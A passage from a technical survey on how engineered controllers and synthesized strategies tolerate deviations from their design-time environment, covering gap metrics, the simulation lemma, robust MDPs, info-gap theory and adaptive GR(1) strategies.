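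Most of the arrows the method considers are also physically impossible. In the factory model, for instance, one arrow would let the machine output a part it never received. Kang (2021), in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, proposes that engineers collect realistic deviations from people who know the domain. They could use the guide words from safety engineers' hazard studies. If a design assumes that a network delivers messages in 50 milliseconds on average, the word "more" suggests a slower network and the word "not" suggests one that fails to deliver. Kang also points out that no practical system can tolerate every deviation, so engineers must choose which ones are worth designing for.

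Shih and colleagues give language models a description of the system and ask them to propose feasible deviations. A program then checks every combination of the proposals. For the factory machine, GPT-5.2 proposed 18 arrows, of which the researchers judged 16 to be physically feasible. The controller tolerates 15 of the 18 together, but it does not tolerate a failed unloading, in which the part stays in the buffer while the controller admits the next one. For the Therac-25, the method again found the danger of changing the beam mode.

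The resulting guarantee covers only the proposed arrows. For the alternating-bit protocol, GPT-5.2 proposed 16 arrows, 10 of them feasible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 168, 60 of them feasible. Only five arrows appeared on both lists, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 feasible arrows, which the envelope computed from its list does not cover. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's longer list, the program had not finished checking the combinations of arrows after 24 hours. Newer language models may propose better lists, but computing an envelope cannot show that the list is complete.

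### New objects and missing moves

All these methods keep the environment's states fixed, so a deviation can connect existing states in new ways but cannot create new ones. If the junction model has no state with a cyclist in it, no set of added arrows can describe a cyclist, and Ego could have a very large envelope and still be unable to handle one. Meira-Góes and colleagues list additional states as future work, but engineers would still have to specify the new states.

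The restriction to safety matters for Ego's second goal, the turn, because removing an arrow can prevent it just as adding one can. If an obstacle blocks the side road, the arrow for the turn disappears, and Ego stays safe but never reaches its destination. Many real deviations both add and remove arrows. For example, on ice, a fast Other gains a slow first move and loses its usual one.

Dony (2025), in *Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event Systems*, studies which deletions leave every reachable state with a route to a designated final state. In one example, a system has a direct arrow to the final state and three indirect routes that all begin with the same arrow. The system tolerates losing the direct arrow, but not losing both the direct arrow and the shared one. Dony's method searches for the smallest sets of arrows whose loss leaves some reachable state without a route,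 instead of testing every possible deletion. Requiring only that a route exists is weaker than Rakow's "eventually", because the environment may never let the system take that route.

For systems with continuous states, *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) goes further beyond safety. It computes how large a disturbance a fixed controller can tolerate when the system must stay within a region, reach it, eventually remain there for good, or keep returning to it. These disturbances can only push the next state some distance from where the model predicts, so they cannot represent a new kind of event.

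### Learned controllers

Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error in a simulator. They then have no small diagram of the controller to analyse, and often no explicit model of the environment. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes deviations as changes to the simulator's settings, such as vehicle mass, wind strength or steering sensitivity.

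The requirements are written in signal temporal logic, which applies operators such as "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities and can include time limits. Each course of events gets a score, which is negative if it violates the requirement and otherwise is the margin by which it meets the requirement. For example, if a signal must stay above 3 and its lowest value is 5, the score is 2. In one benchmark, a simulated car must always stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit.

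A controller tolerates a combination of settings if no course of events possible under those settings has a negative value. Its tolerance is the largest region containing only such combinations. This region is unique because each combination passes or fails independently of the others, whereas transitions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

Nobody can compute the set of tolerated deviations exactly when the controller and the simulator are black boxes. Proving that even one deviation belongs to the set requires ruling out a violation in every possible run, and a simulator only produces individual runs. The set may also have holes or consist of separate pieces, so a strategy that tolerates two deviations may not tolerate the ones between them.

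When the system's equations are known, the method in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) calculates the largest tolerable disturbance, exactly for linear systems with certain requirements and approximately for others. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) extends the approach to signal temporal logic in continuous time. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) designs controllers that tolerate the largest possible disturbance.

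For black boxes, Zhang and colleagues replace the question with one they can answer by simulation. They look for a violation as close as possible to the design settings, because they assume small deviations are more likely in practice. An outer search varies the settings, and for each choice an inner search looks for the worst course of events. Both searches use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best candidates.

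An optional heuristic compares the worst course of events under the new settings with the worst one under the design settings. In the car benchmark, two proposals were almost equally far from the design (0.190 and 0.184) and left almost the same margin (0.130 and 0.125), but their similarity scores differed more (0.900 and 0.995). The heuristic favours the first proposal because its lower similarity score means the car's behaviour has already changed more.

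The researchers compared this method with existing tools, which they adapted to search for settings and courses of events in a single step. Each method had three runs per benchmark, with 10,000 simulations per run. The table shows the distance from the design settings to the closest violation found.

| Benchmark | Single-step search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
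| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Landing a spacecraft | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Driving along a track | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Controlling a water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found a closer violation than the single-step search wherever both could run, and the heuristic improved on it in four of the six benchmarks. Each violation is a definite result that the engineers can reproduce and use to retrain the controller.

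The same results show that a search can miss violations that exist. The single-step search found no violation for the spacecraft, but the two-layer search found 74, the closest at a distance of 0.026. For the cruise control, the search with the heuristic found nothing closer than 0.138, although there was a violation at 0.110, so treating 0.138 as the limit of safe operation would be wrong. The distances in the table are therefore upper limits on the distance within which every deviation from a controller's design settings is safe.

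Statistics can support a weaker positive claim. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates upper bounds on the probability that a learned controller fails under given settings. In one experiment, it ran a driving controller 10,000 times for each combination of mass and friction, and required a failure probability below 5%. With both at their design values, the car failed in 19.9% of runs, and the upper bound was 20.9%. The bound rose to 22.6% with 25% more friction, and fell to 19.1% with 25% more mass and 25% less friction. The controller already missed the 5% requirement at the design values, and the deviations made little difference.

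If a controller completes 10,000 independent runs without a failure, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 runs. This guarantee applies only to the settings tested, and it is weaker than the requirement of Zhang and colleagues, which allows no violations.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) tests many settings, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure. It varies eight conditions for a robot that picks up and places objects, including friction, the object's mass and shape, and the number of obstacles. Softness is not one of the eight, so passing the tests does not show whether the robot can pick up an object that deforms in its grip.

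## Distance from the design model and the margin of a strategy

Computing a whole tolerated set is practical only for small systems. An approach that needs less computation compares two numbers, the distance between the design-time domain and the application domain, and the strategy's margin. The strategy is certain to meet its requirement at any distance below the margin, so the system can keep making its own decisions there. How engineers measure distance matters a great deal. In the junction example, measuring it as the number of tiles by which Other's starting position had shifted gave no usable cut-off. For one class of systems, control theorists found a good measure more than forty years ago.

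### The gap metric

In control theory the strategy is a controller, which reads a plant's output and sets its input. The basic requirement is stability, meaning that disturbances die out instead of growing. Zames and El-Sakkary introduced the gap metric in 1980 to measure how far apart two plants are for the purpose of stability. The finite-energy pairs of input and output signals that are possible for a plant form a subspace of the space of all signal pairs. *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (Georgiou and Smith, 2008) defines the gap between two plants as the norm of the difference between the orthogonal projections onto their subspaces. The gap lies between 0 and 1 and behaves roughly like the sine of the angle between the subspaces.

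The margin is a property of the plant and controller together, equal to 1 divided by the largest factor by which the loop can amplify disturbances. By the theorem, a controller that stabilises the design plant also stabilises every plant within gap b of it if and only if b is smaller than the margin. No larger threshold would give the same guarantee, because once b reaches the margin, the controller fails to stabilise at least one plant within that distance.

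Vinnicombe's ν-gap, from 1993, is easier to calculate and never larger than the gap, and the same theorem holds for it. For plants with one input and one output, Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, give the formula

δ = max over ω of |P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the plants' responses to an oscillation of frequency ω. The formula applies only if the two plants pass a test that counts how often a certain curve winds around a point. Otherwise the ν-gap is 1. The test is essential: as Georgiou and Smith point out, without it the distance can shrink to zero while the controller keeps failing.

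The table applies the formula to three deviations. Here y is the output, ẏ is its rate of change, and u is the input. The controller always sets u = −y, and its margin on each design plant is 0.71.

| Design plant | Actual plant | ν-gap | Actual plant under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ẏ = −y + 100u | ẏ = y + 100u | 0.02 | stable |
| ẏ = 0.01u | ẏ = −0.01u | 1 | unstable |
| ẏ = −y + 100u | ẏ = −y | 0.99995 | stable |

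Engineers who compared the plants without the controller would misjudge both cases. In the first row, one plant's output fades without a controller and the other's grows without limit, but under control they become ẏ = −101y and ẏ = −99y, which are almost the same. In the second row, the plants look alike without a controller, and with a constant input of 1 their outputs differ by only 0.2 after ten seconds. But the actual plant responds in the wrong direction, so the controller amplifies every disturbance instead of damping it.

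In the third row, the actuator has come loose. The ν-gap is far above the margin, yet the output still settles because this plant settles by itself. *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems* (2020) states the theorem as an exact test for each plant, and this row is a counterexample to that version. The converse guarantees only that the controller fails to stabilize some plant at that distance, which need not be this one.

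A second exact result fixes the two plants and varies the controller. Guerrero and colleagues state that the ν-gap between two plants is at most β if and only if every controller whose margin on the first exceeds β also stabilises the second. So for any β smaller than the gap, some controller with a margin above β on the first plant fails to stabilise the second. *The new ν-metric induces the classical gap topology* (2010) shows, for an extended version of the metric, that a deviation reduces the margin by at most its own size. In the first row, the margin falls from 0.71 to 0.70.

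Some plants leave little margin for any controller. Georgiou and Smith calculate the best achievable margin for a simple model of a bicycle with a steered rear wheel. It is very small at low speeds and zero at 1.5 metres per second. At that speed no controller can keep the bicycle upright, so the engineers have to change the bicycle or its speed.

These results cover only the stability of linear plants whose laws do not change over time. To apply them, engineers must know the actual plant or use measurements to estimate its distance from the design model, as Guerrero and colleagues do in simulations of gas turbines.

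### How much value a fixed strategy can lose

Researchers often model systems that choose among discrete actions with a Markov decision process, a transition system with probabilities and rewards. At each step the system takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a random next state. The value of a strategy (here usually called a policy) is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

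Suppose that the design model and the true model have the same rewards, and that their transition probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of next states. For a strategy that depends only on the current state, four steps bound the change in value:

1. In the true model, the value of state s is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state: V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′). The same holds for V̂ and P̂ in the design model.
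2. Subtracting gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V̂(s′).
3. Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The first sum contributes at most γD. The second contributes at most γε/(1 − γ), because it shifts at most ε of probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ).
4. So D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), and therefore D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

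For γ = 0.9 the bound is 90ε. A loss of at most 1 on the scale of 10 therefore requires ε of about 0.011 or less.

This result is known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the loss when ε is large, because it recounts the same misplaced probability at every step. Their exact bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For γ = 0.9, it keeps the loss within 1 point if ε is at most 0.0123. At ε = 0.11, the simple bound allows a loss of all 10 points, while the exact bound allows a loss of 5.

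Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that their bound is exact. In the design model, the system stays in the first state forever and earns 1 per step. In the true model, it slips into the second state with probability ε at each step, then stays there forever and earns nothing. The table shows how the discount factor affects the result. The last column gives the value that remains if ε is 0.01.

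| γ | Value without slipping | ε for a 10% loss, simple bound | ε for a 10% loss, exact bound | Value left at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0123 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00101 | 0.00112 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.000100 | 0.000111 | 91 |

The same 1% error reduces the value by 8% in the first row and by 91% in the last. A small deviation can therefore be fatal to a system that must keep working for a long time. Rakow's goal levels are even stricter, because any positive probability of a collision reduces the level to 0.

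A large deviation can be harmless if it affects only states that the strategy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that takes this into account. It replaces the largest total variation with an average, weighted by how often the strategy visits each state in one of the two models. Engineers can compute the weights from the design model. A landslide in the side road then adds to the distance for Ego but not for a car that never turns. So this distance, unlike the gap, depends on the strategy as well as the two domains.

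The bounds so far compare one strategy in two models. Engineers may also want to know how their strategy compares with the best one for the application domain. Lobel and Parr show that a strategy optimised on the wrong model falls short of the best one by at most twice the bound, or 180ε for γ = 0.9. The shortfall is therefore guaranteed to stay below 1 if ε is below about 0.0056.

### Distances between courses of events

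Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a robot arm always stops at 10 centimetres in the model and at 10.1 centimetres in reality, the total variation is 1, the same as for a much larger error. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.1 centimetres.

Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, compare how one program behaves in different environments. They describe a program and its environment by a sequence of probability distributions over data such as positions, one for each time step. A penalty function scores the data according to the program's aims. The distance between two sequences is the largest Wasserstein distance between their penalties at any time. It can be one-sided,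 so a program that does better than intended gets a distance of zero.

The researchers then distinguish two ways of coping with a deviation. If a gust of wind hits a drone, a reliable program keeps it close to its planned path throughout, while an adaptable program may let it be blown off course at first but brings it back within a set time. At the junction, Ego needs reliability, because returning to the correct path after a collision is no use.

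This distance compares results, so it is small for a program that handles the gust well and large for one that doesn't. It is a good measure of the damage a deviation causes, but engineers have to simulate the program in the changed environment to obtain it, so they cannot use it to predict the damage from the environment alone. Bisimulation metrics, which Lobel and Parr mention, combine differences in rewards and transitions into one number and can compare models with entirely different states. In principle, such a metric could compare a junction with cyclists to one without, once somebody has modelled the cyclists.

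### Planning for a set of models

Engineers who doubt their model can also design for several models at once. In a robust Markov decision process, they specify a set of possible transition probabilities, such as all those within the error bars of their data, and look for the strategy with the best worst-case value over the set.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two models. One action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the system returns to the start. The models differ in which action is the good one. For γ = 0.9, a strategy that ignores the past can guarantee at most 2.37, by tossing a coin each time. A strategy that tosses a coin once, observes the result and then always chooses the right action guarantees 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. The two models are as far apart as total variation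 allows, so the value bound gives no useful guarantee. The second strategy still loses less than a tenth of the value, because one step shows which model is true.

The advantage disappears if the set also includes a model in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. In that model there is nothing to learn, and no strategy can guarantee more than 2.37. Adding this model makes the problem harder even though it lies halfway between the other two.

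Robust strategies are also hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for a general set, even finding the worst-case value of a given strategy is NP-hard, so no fast method is known or expected. The usual remedy is to assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. If the set is also convex and closed, efficient algorithms exist, and the best strategy needs no memory of the past.

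Real deviations often affect many states together. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from which we can calculate how much ignoring this weakens a guarantee. Two companies share a river, and each can treat its wastewater or discharge it. If only one treats its water, the river's quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x and then stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is unknown and lies between 0 and 0.25. The chance that quality rises in the first step and stays high in the second is the product of these probabilities, which is never below 0.375. If we ignored the shared x and let the two probabilities vary independently over the same ranges, both could be 0.5, and the guarantee would drop to 0.25.

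Hidden-model planning avoids the assumption of independence and also allows for poor sensors. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) considers a finite list of models with the same actions and observations. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the system observes its state only partially.) One model is true throughout, but the system is not told which. Earlier methods typically let the environment change completely at each step, which can make strategies overcautious.

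In a small example, a robot crosses a grid while the wind pushes it south. A rock lies in one of three places. The robot can't see its own position but can detect whether the rock is in its current row. With a strategy optimised for one of the rock's positions, the robot hits the rock at least once on average in at least one of the other two. With the robust strategy, the robot uses only two memory states to work out where the rock is, and its chance of hitting the rock is at most about 2% in all three cases.

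To find such strategies, the algorithm repeatedly uses a verification program to identify the model on which the current strategy does worst, then adjusts the strategy to do better on that model. The program groups models that behave alike in a given state, so it does not need to check them one at a time. In the largest test, which had more than 131,000 models, the best competing method achieved 64% of the new method's worst-case score. However, planning for more models did not always help. With a one-hour limit, a strategy trained on ten models from a list of 1,600 did better in the worst case across the list than one trained on all 1,600.

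Finding the best strategy is undecidable in general, so the algorithm may miss it, but the worst-case score of the strategy it finds is still a guarantee for every model on the list. AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) adds that all the tests used simulated environments with discrete states, and that real deployment will have to handle continuous ones. For Ego, the list might contain junctions where Other starts on tile 4, 5 or 6, and the guarantee would then cover tile 5 without any measure of distance.

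Berthon and colleagues check claims about several agents, each with limited memory and its own partial view, when every transition probability may be off by up to ε. In their river example, one company that treats its water can guarantee high water quality at the next step with probability at least 0.5. This guarantee has no margin, so it fails for any positive ε. With an ε of 0.05, for example, the true probability may be 0.45. The two companies' joint guarantee of 0.95 still holds at that ε.

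Their definition of robustness is too weak for Rakow's question, because it only requires that each perturbed system have a suitable strategy, which can differ from system to system. Engineers who have to install one strategy in advance need it to work in all of them. The paper also shows that the difficulty of checking robustness depends on how the probabilities can vary. Checking whether all strategies reach a target with the required probability takes polynomial time if each probability varies separately by up to ε, but no polynomial-time method is known if the probabilities depend on an unlimited number of shared parameters. If the agents have unlimited memory, the general problem is undecidable.

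### Info-gap robustness

All these methods need either a distance to the true domain or a set that contains it. Info-gap decision theory is meant for cases where engineers have an estimate but no idea how wrong it is. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, starts with a family of sets U(α) around the estimate that grow with α. At α = 0, the set typically contains only the estimate. The robustness of a design is the largest α for which the design meets its requirement everywhere in U(α).

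Ben-Haim's first example is a beam fixed at one end. The engineers expect a uniform load, but the true load may differ from it by up to α at any point. They choose the beam's shape for a given mass and require that the stress never exceed a limit. For the best shape, a steady taper, the robustness is the expected load multiplied by (limit ÷ lowest achievable stress − 1). If the limit is 20% above the lowest achievable stress, the beam can tolerate a load error of up to 20% at every point. If the limit equals the lowest achievable stress, the robustness is zero, and even the slightest extra load can push the stress over the limit.

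Ben-Haim concludes that engineers should aim for good performance instead of the best. But in this example, the taper is both the best-performing shape and the most robust one at every limit. The strict requirement is what reduces robustness, as with the company's promise of 0.5. In other problems, a design that performs slightly worse on the estimate can be more robust than the optimal one.

Moshe Sniedovich objects that this measure examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. His *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) calls it "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which are likely. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) illustrates the problem with two decisions. In a numerical version, the estimate is 0 and the true value could be any number. Decision A succeeds only between −2 and 2, while decision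 B fails only between 1 and 1.5. The info-gap robustness of A is 2 and that of B is 1, so A ranks higher although it fails almost everywhere.

Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, because α has no upper limit and the sets usually expand without bound. Ben-Haim also argues that it is not a worst-case analysis in the ordinary sense, since an unbounded family of sets has no worst case. Sniedovich disputes this too, arguing in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* that the robustness measure is a simple instance of Wald's maximin model, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

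Ben-Haim is right that nobody has to fix α in advance. But the calculation stops at the first failure, so outcomes beyond it don't affect the ranking. Sniedovich's objection therefore holds whenever the truth may be far from the estimate. It is weaker when engineers have good reason to expect the application domain to be close to the design-time domain, as when a warehouse robot moves to a similar warehouse.

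The junction has the same structure as the example with A and B. Ego's strategy has a robustness of zero, measured in tiles from the designed starting position, because it already fails at tile 5. A strategy that worked at tile 5 but failed at every tile beyond it would rank higher, even if Other nearly always started on tile 6.

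## Strategies for environments that break some of the assumptions

A distance summarises a deviation in one number, but engineers often describe the design-time domain as a list of separate assumptions. A deviation can then break one assumption while the others still hold. A system built for this case may still achieve most of its goals.

### What the usual specification leaves open

Programs that construct strategies usually start from an assumption-guarantee specification, which has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. This specification is in the class GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", which is popular because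 strategies can be constructed much faster for it than for temporal logic in general.

A specification that says the assumptions imply the guarantees is violated only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. If one door jams for good, the assumptions are false, so the robot meets its specification whatever it does, and it may stop cleaning even the rooms it can still reach. The robot can also break the assumptions itself by parking beside a door and blocking it forever, which meets the specification without any cleaning.

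*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a system whose guarantees depend on assumptions about its environment to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. The paper also describes a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving all of them, although it could have answered a little more slowly or turned one plane away. The specification doesn't rule out such behaviour, and a synthesis program may even produce it because it makes the circuit smaller.

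The standard method for GR(1) closes part of this loophole by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. However, the loophole remains for "eventually" goals. In one of the survey's examples, the assumptions are that a client sends infinitely many requests and never repeats a request before the system has granted it. The system must eventually grant each request. If it never grants any, the client has to either stop sending requests or repeat one. Either breaks an assumption, so the system meets its specification.

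The problem also occurs in recent robotics work. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a progress condition that a robot can satisfy through failed attempts. If one of its capabilities keeps failing, the robot meets the condition without ever reaching its goal. The paper still uses this condition in its demonstrations, because the choice of condition strongly affects whether a strategy exists, how long it takes to find and how large it is.

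### Keeping more of the guarantees

The simplest repair is to require something of the system even when assumptions break. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) sets a minimum number of guarantees that the system must still meet for each number of broken assumptions. Suppose the cleaning robot starts in the hall of a small flat, where door A leads from the hall to the kitchen and door B from the kitchen to the bedroom. If one door jams, the specification can require the robot to clean only one room, because the jammed door may be A. The robot could still clean two rooms if the jammed door were B, but a count of broken assumptions doesn't distinguish between the doors.

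As with Ego's turn, the robot can never rule out that a jammed door will eventually open. *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* concludes that the system must try to fulfil its guarantees under all circumstances, without knowing whether the assumptions hold.

Safety assumptions are easier in this respect because their violations are visible at once. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu construct k-resilient strategies. Bloem and colleagues explain in their 2014 survey that a system with such a strategy meets all its guarantees as long as no more than k violations occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover. If tolerating violations of one assumption means not tolerating violations of another, the method lists all the best trade-offs for the engineers to choose from. Ego's strategy at the junction is not even 1-resilient, because a collision occurs if a fast Other pulls away slowly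 just once.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) requires only that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. Tolerating more disturbances can mean meeting the specification less well, as an example in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) shows.

Robust linear temporal logic grades violations by severity. It has the same formulas as ordinary temporal logic but five truth values instead of two. For the formula "always p", Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, explain them as follows:

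| Truth value | When "always p" has this value |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p fails at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

The implication "if always p, then always q" is fully true only if the value of "always q" is at least as high as that of "always p". Suppose p means a corridor is clear and q means a delivery robot is on time. If people block the corridor for a while and then leave it clear for good, the robot may be late for a while but must then stay on time. If they keep blocking and clearing it, the robot must be on time again and again.

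The grades are coarse, since one blocked step and a million blocked steps both give 0111. They are also unsuitable for Ego's most important goal. If q means "no collision", a single broken assumption lowers the requirement to 0111, which permits any finite number of collisions. The requirement in the RATSY paper has the same weakness. Engineers can use either requirement for goals such as punctuality, but they have to state separately that collisions must never happen.

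Nayak and colleagues also want the system to take advantage of an environment that is less hostile than it could be. In one of their games, the system can ensure only that p holds infinitely often against a perfect opponent, but if the opponent makes a certain mistake, the system can make p hold permanently from then on. An ordinary winning strategy may miss this chance and return to the start, because it only has to achieve the worst-case result. An adaptive strategy always aims for the best value still achievable. The worst-case time to compute one grows no faster than for ordinary temporal-logic synthesis.

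### When no strategy can guarantee success

Sometimes a broken assumption leaves no strategy that is certain to succeed. *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) describes a robot that has to move a box while a person in the same workspace can always interfere. Standard synthesis finds no winning strategy, so it returns nothing, even though the robot could still try to move the box.

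They compare strategies by the cost of completing the task, which is infinite if the robot never completes it. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the person does, and better in at least one case. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Admissible strategies always exist, unlike the dominant strategies that Finkbeiner uses. Both turns are admissible in the filling-station example. Best-effort synthesis, which Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin proposed in 2021, applies the same idea to goals that a system either reaches or misses.

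Muvvala and Lahijanian consider best-effort strategies too optimistic for robots, and admissibility alone too permissive. When their robot builds an arch out of blocks, it has two admissible opening moves, but only one ensures that finishing always remains possible. They therefore rank the robot's aims. It should guarantee success if it can, while leaving room for a person to help. Otherwise, it should never make the task impossible. If it can't ensure that either, it should assume that the person won't always make the worst possible move. Their algorithm finds such strategies in polynomial time.

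### One strategy for each set of assumptions

Krishna and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They want a strategy to be graceful, meaning that the environment can always still meet all its assumptions, which rules out parking beside a door. They also want it to be robust, meaning that no other graceful strategy dominates it by meeting more guarantees without relying on more assumptions. The obvious way to compute such a strategy takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

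Their method avoids this by computing a library in advance, with one graceful strategy for each subset of the assumptions. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible if exactly those assumptions hold. For the flat with two doors, the library has four entries, assuming that the robot is in the hall when a door jams:

| Doors that keep opening | Rooms the robot can keep visiting |
|---|---|
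| A and B | hall, kitchen, bedroom |
| only A | hall, kitchen |
| only B | hall |
| neither | hall |

The robot has no information about which row applies, so it runs a monitor for each door. The monitor keeps a score w between 0 and 1 and a decay rate α. Whenever the door is open, the monitor resets w to 1 and shrinks α by a fixed factor. Whenever the door is closed, it multiplies w by 1 − α, so w falls more slowly after each successive opening. If a door keeps opening and the gaps between openings never exceed some fixed length, w approaches 1, even if that length is unknown. If the door stops opening for good, w approaches 0.

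The scores then determine a probability for each subset, and at every step the robot uses these probabilities to draw which subset's strategy to follow. A subset gets a high probability if all its assumptions have high scores and all the others have low scores. Suppose that after 1,000 steps door A has a score of 0.9, door B has 0.1, and an extra monitor, which checks whether any door opens, also shows 0.9. By the paper's formulas, the robot then follows the strategy for "only A" with probability 86%, the strategy for both doors with 11%, and each of the other two with about 1%.

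By the main theorem, if the environment is non-adversarial, the robot eventually settles, with probability 1, on the library strategy for the assumptions that really hold. The proof is difficult because the robot's choices and observations affect each other. A small correction in the formulas solves this by keeping every strategy in use for long enough. The correction shrinks so slowly that uninterrupted runs of a single strategy, of any given length, keep recurring.

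The theorem does not cover irreversible early mistakes. If the robot takes a one-way route into a worse part of the building while it is still learning, the definition of success counts only how well it does in that part.

### The assumption that the environment is not hostile

Here, an environment is "non-adversarial" if it meets two conditions. First, which assumptions hold in the long run must not depend on the robot's strategy, as long as that strategy is graceful. Second, against any fixed strategy, the assumptions that hold must recur within a bounded time. This excludes a door that closes whenever the robot approaches. Such a door would defeat any strategy, but no real flat has one.

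The condition is reasonable for doors but less so for drivers. If drivers give way to assertive cars but not to timid ones, the truth of the assumption "others give way" depends on how the car drives. A car that drives timidly while learning could then conclude that nobody gives way, and its timid driving would keep confirming this.

### What the experiments measured

Krishna and colleagues tested the method on 12 small problems with two or three assumptions each. They compared their program with a direct combination of the 2010 approach and gracefulness. The table shows five of the problems. The last column gives the average number of steps before the probability of choosing the right strategy rose above 99% and stayed there.

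| Problem | Assumptions | New method | Direct combination | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2 | 7 s | 1 s | 193 |
| Lift | 2 | 6 s | 2 s | 97 |
| Lift | 3 | 275 s | 390 s | 198 |
| Scheduler | 2 | 7 s | 13 s | 124 |
| Scheduler | 3 | 2,787 s | over an hour | 274 |

The new method was faster on 8 of the 12 problems, and its advantage grew with the size of the problem. But it needed 46 minutes for a scheduler with three assumptions, and the library doubles with each further assumption. Engineers can do this work before deployment, so the time matters less than it would during operation.

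The step counts do not match the formulas in the paper. When one of two assumptions holds, the slowly shrinking correction limits the probability of choosing the right strategy to about 94% after 274 steps, even if both monitors are already certain. The robot would still eventually settle on the right strategy with this correction, but the tested program presumably uses a smaller one.

A more serious limitation is that the monitor's tolerance grows over time, so it reacts slowly if a door jams after a long period of normal operation. In the experiments, the environment settled into its final behaviour within the first few hundred steps. The figures below follow from the monitor's rules and the experimental settings (an initial decay rate of 0.5 and a factor of 0.9).

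| Steps on which the door has been open | Score after 10 closed steps | Closed steps until the score is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 1,785 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | about 347,000 |

If door B jams after 100 open steps while door A keeps working, by the paper's formulas the strategy for both doors remains the robot's most likely choice for about 45,000 steps. The theorem still holds because it sets no time limit. Engineers could set a minimum decay rate, but then the score of a working door would keep dropping between openings instead of approaching 1, and the proof would no longer apply. The method is therefore better at learning what kind of environment a system has entered than at detecting changes in a familiar one.

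### Changing the specification or the robot

When an assumption fails, engineers can change the specification instead of switching strategies. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) look for the smallest change that allows for the observed violation and still leaves a winning strategy.

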